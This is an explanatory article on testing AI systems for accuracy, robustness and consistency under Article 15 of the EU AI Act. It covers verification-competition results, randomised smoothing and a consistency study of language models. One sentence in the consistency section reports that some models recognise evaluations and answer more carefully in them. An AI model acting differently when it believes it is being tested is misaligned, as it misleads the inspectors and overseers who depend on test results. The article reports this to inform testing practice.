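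Size is not the only obstacle. The tool answered every question about VGG-16, some of which allowed only one pixel to change, but left 77 unanswered for transformers with a tiny fraction as many parameters. Transformers, which include language models, use more complicated operations than the sums and cut-offs in the loan example. The transformer questions were also deliberately hard, because most of those that a simple method could settle had been removed.

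Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions and got full marks, but it gave 10 wrong answers on other networks. A counterexample would expose a false proof, and the setters had removed the questions with known counterexamples. The results therefore don't show whether ACT outperformed the other tools or its proofs were wrong.

Verification tools can also make errors. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong or unsupported answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Most tools also assume exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds numbers, which can change the result when a score is very close to the limit. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

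Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this lowers its accuracy. One competition network sorts small photos into ten categories. When its developers trained it to withstand changes of up to 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, it classified 84% of test photos correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66% were both correct and stable under such changes. With training for changes of up to 8 steps, these figures fell to 57% and 35%. Article 15 requires both accuracy and robustness, and leaves the provider to balance them.

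Language models are far larger. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025 with public weights, has about a trillion parameters, more than ten million times as many as those small transformers.

### Randomised smoothing

There is a way to get a guarantee for a large model without analysing its weights. In randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in a 2019 paper, the system adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the model gives that answer with a probability of at least p (which must be more than half), the majority answer is the same for every input within a distance

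R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and distance means the ordinary straight-line distance between two points.

For the same applicant and σ = 0.1, the network accepts about 96% of the noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.96) is 1.75, so R is 0.175. In this case, that is exactly the applicant's distance from the nearest rejection, at savings of 0.125. In practice the provider has to estimate p. If the network accepts 960 of 1,000 copies, the provider can be 99% confident that p is at least 94%, which reduces R to about 0.16.

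The guarantee covers the majority vote, not a single run of the model. The provider would therefore have to put the slow version on the market, which in this example runs the model 1,000 times for each decision. More noise gives a larger radius, but only as long as the model can still cope with the noisy inputs. Words can't be changed by small amounts of noise, so versions for text delete or replace words at random instead, and their guarantee holds for a limited number of changed words. These versions also need a fixed set of answers to count, such as "accept" and "reject". The majority answer is much less clear when 1,000 runs produce 1,000 different letters to a customer.

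### Testing whether models are consistent

For language models, the main evidence comes from running them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of 18 models, is the most useful recent test for Article 15's "consistent" performance. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that need the same skill but change the names, the order or the layout.

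The researchers put every question to every model six times. They then calculated how often a single answer was right and how often a model would answer every question in a family correctly on all four tries, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
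| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try and averaged 86% on the stricter measure. If GPT-6.2 Astra had had the same 2.2% chance of a mistake on every try, it would have got 70% of the families completely right (0.978 to the power of 16). It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right in six tries, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

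To find these errors, an inspector needs to both repeat questions and vary them. Repeating a question exposes inconsistent answers, but not an error that the model makes every time on a variant nobody has asked about. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three caused hardly any trouble.

These figures overstate how often the models fail at easy tasks in general. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models got it wrong, and they dropped a family if more than one of four human testers got its original question wrong. The testers still got only 91% of the remaining original questions right, fewer than the best models did on a single try. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which would matter little to a bank whose applications are plain text.

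The design would transfer well to a high-risk system. An inspector could take 100 real loan applications, write three variants of each that ought to get the same decision (for example, with the fields reordered or the employer's name spelled out), and run the original and each variant four times. Those 1,600 runs would probably take a machine an afternoon. The accuracy figure that providers must declare under Article 15 doesn't have to reflect consistency across variants or repeated runs, so a provider could truthfully declare 98% for a model that is much less consistent. The test works best on live traffic, because some models recognise evaluations and may answer more carefully in them.

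### What a proof about small changes leaves out

Even a perfect proof of local robustness might rule out few of the failures that paragraph 4 of Article 15 covers. When the clerk enters a monthly income instead of a yearly one, the input changes by a factor of 12, which is far outside any ε that a tool could handle. The same goes for a missing field, or a recession that changes who applies for loans. Local robustness became a research topic because attackers could fool image classifiers with changes too small for people to see, so it fits the paragraph on attacks better. A proof does still help with accidental changes of that size, since it covers every small change, whatever the cause.

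Local robustness also doesn't guarantee correct answers. A network that rejects everybody is locally robust at every input and for every ε. Sometimes a small change in the input should change the answer. In the Google study, 8% of wrong answers came from models that gave the well-known answer to a familiar puzzle, or accepted a false premise, without accounting for the altered detail. Those models were too stable, yet a proof of local robustness would have counted in their favour.

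Verification researchers can reply that ε is just the simplest specification, and that their tools accept others. One set of questions in the competition joins a classifier to a second network that generates realistic distortions of an image, and the tools must determine whether the classifier handles all of them. α,β-CROWN decided all 72 questions. Another set concerns networks that control machines, and the requirement covers every state the machine can be in, rather than only inputs near one example. Specifications in this year's new format can also compare several runs of a network. A tool can then check, without any small radius, whether a higher income could ever lower an applicant's score with everything else equal. The competition included 50 questions of this type about networks for aircraft collision warnings, and several tools found a counterexample for every one.

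This reply works well for small networks with a few numerical inputs, such as many credit-scoring models. It gets weaker as the inputs become richer. A proof about generated distortions covers only the distortions the generator can produce. The questions about camera movement allow a shift of about a hundredth of a millimetre, and a robot's camera moves much more than that.

The competition's sentence classifier shows what tools can verify for text. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. The tools prove properties of the small network but don't check the language model. Each requirement covers every point in a box around the numbers for several phrasings of one question. Many of those points may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples could be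 harmless. The classifier's designers suggest using such verified networks as filters in front of larger models. A bank could similarly let a small, verifiable network make the decision and have the language model write the letter.
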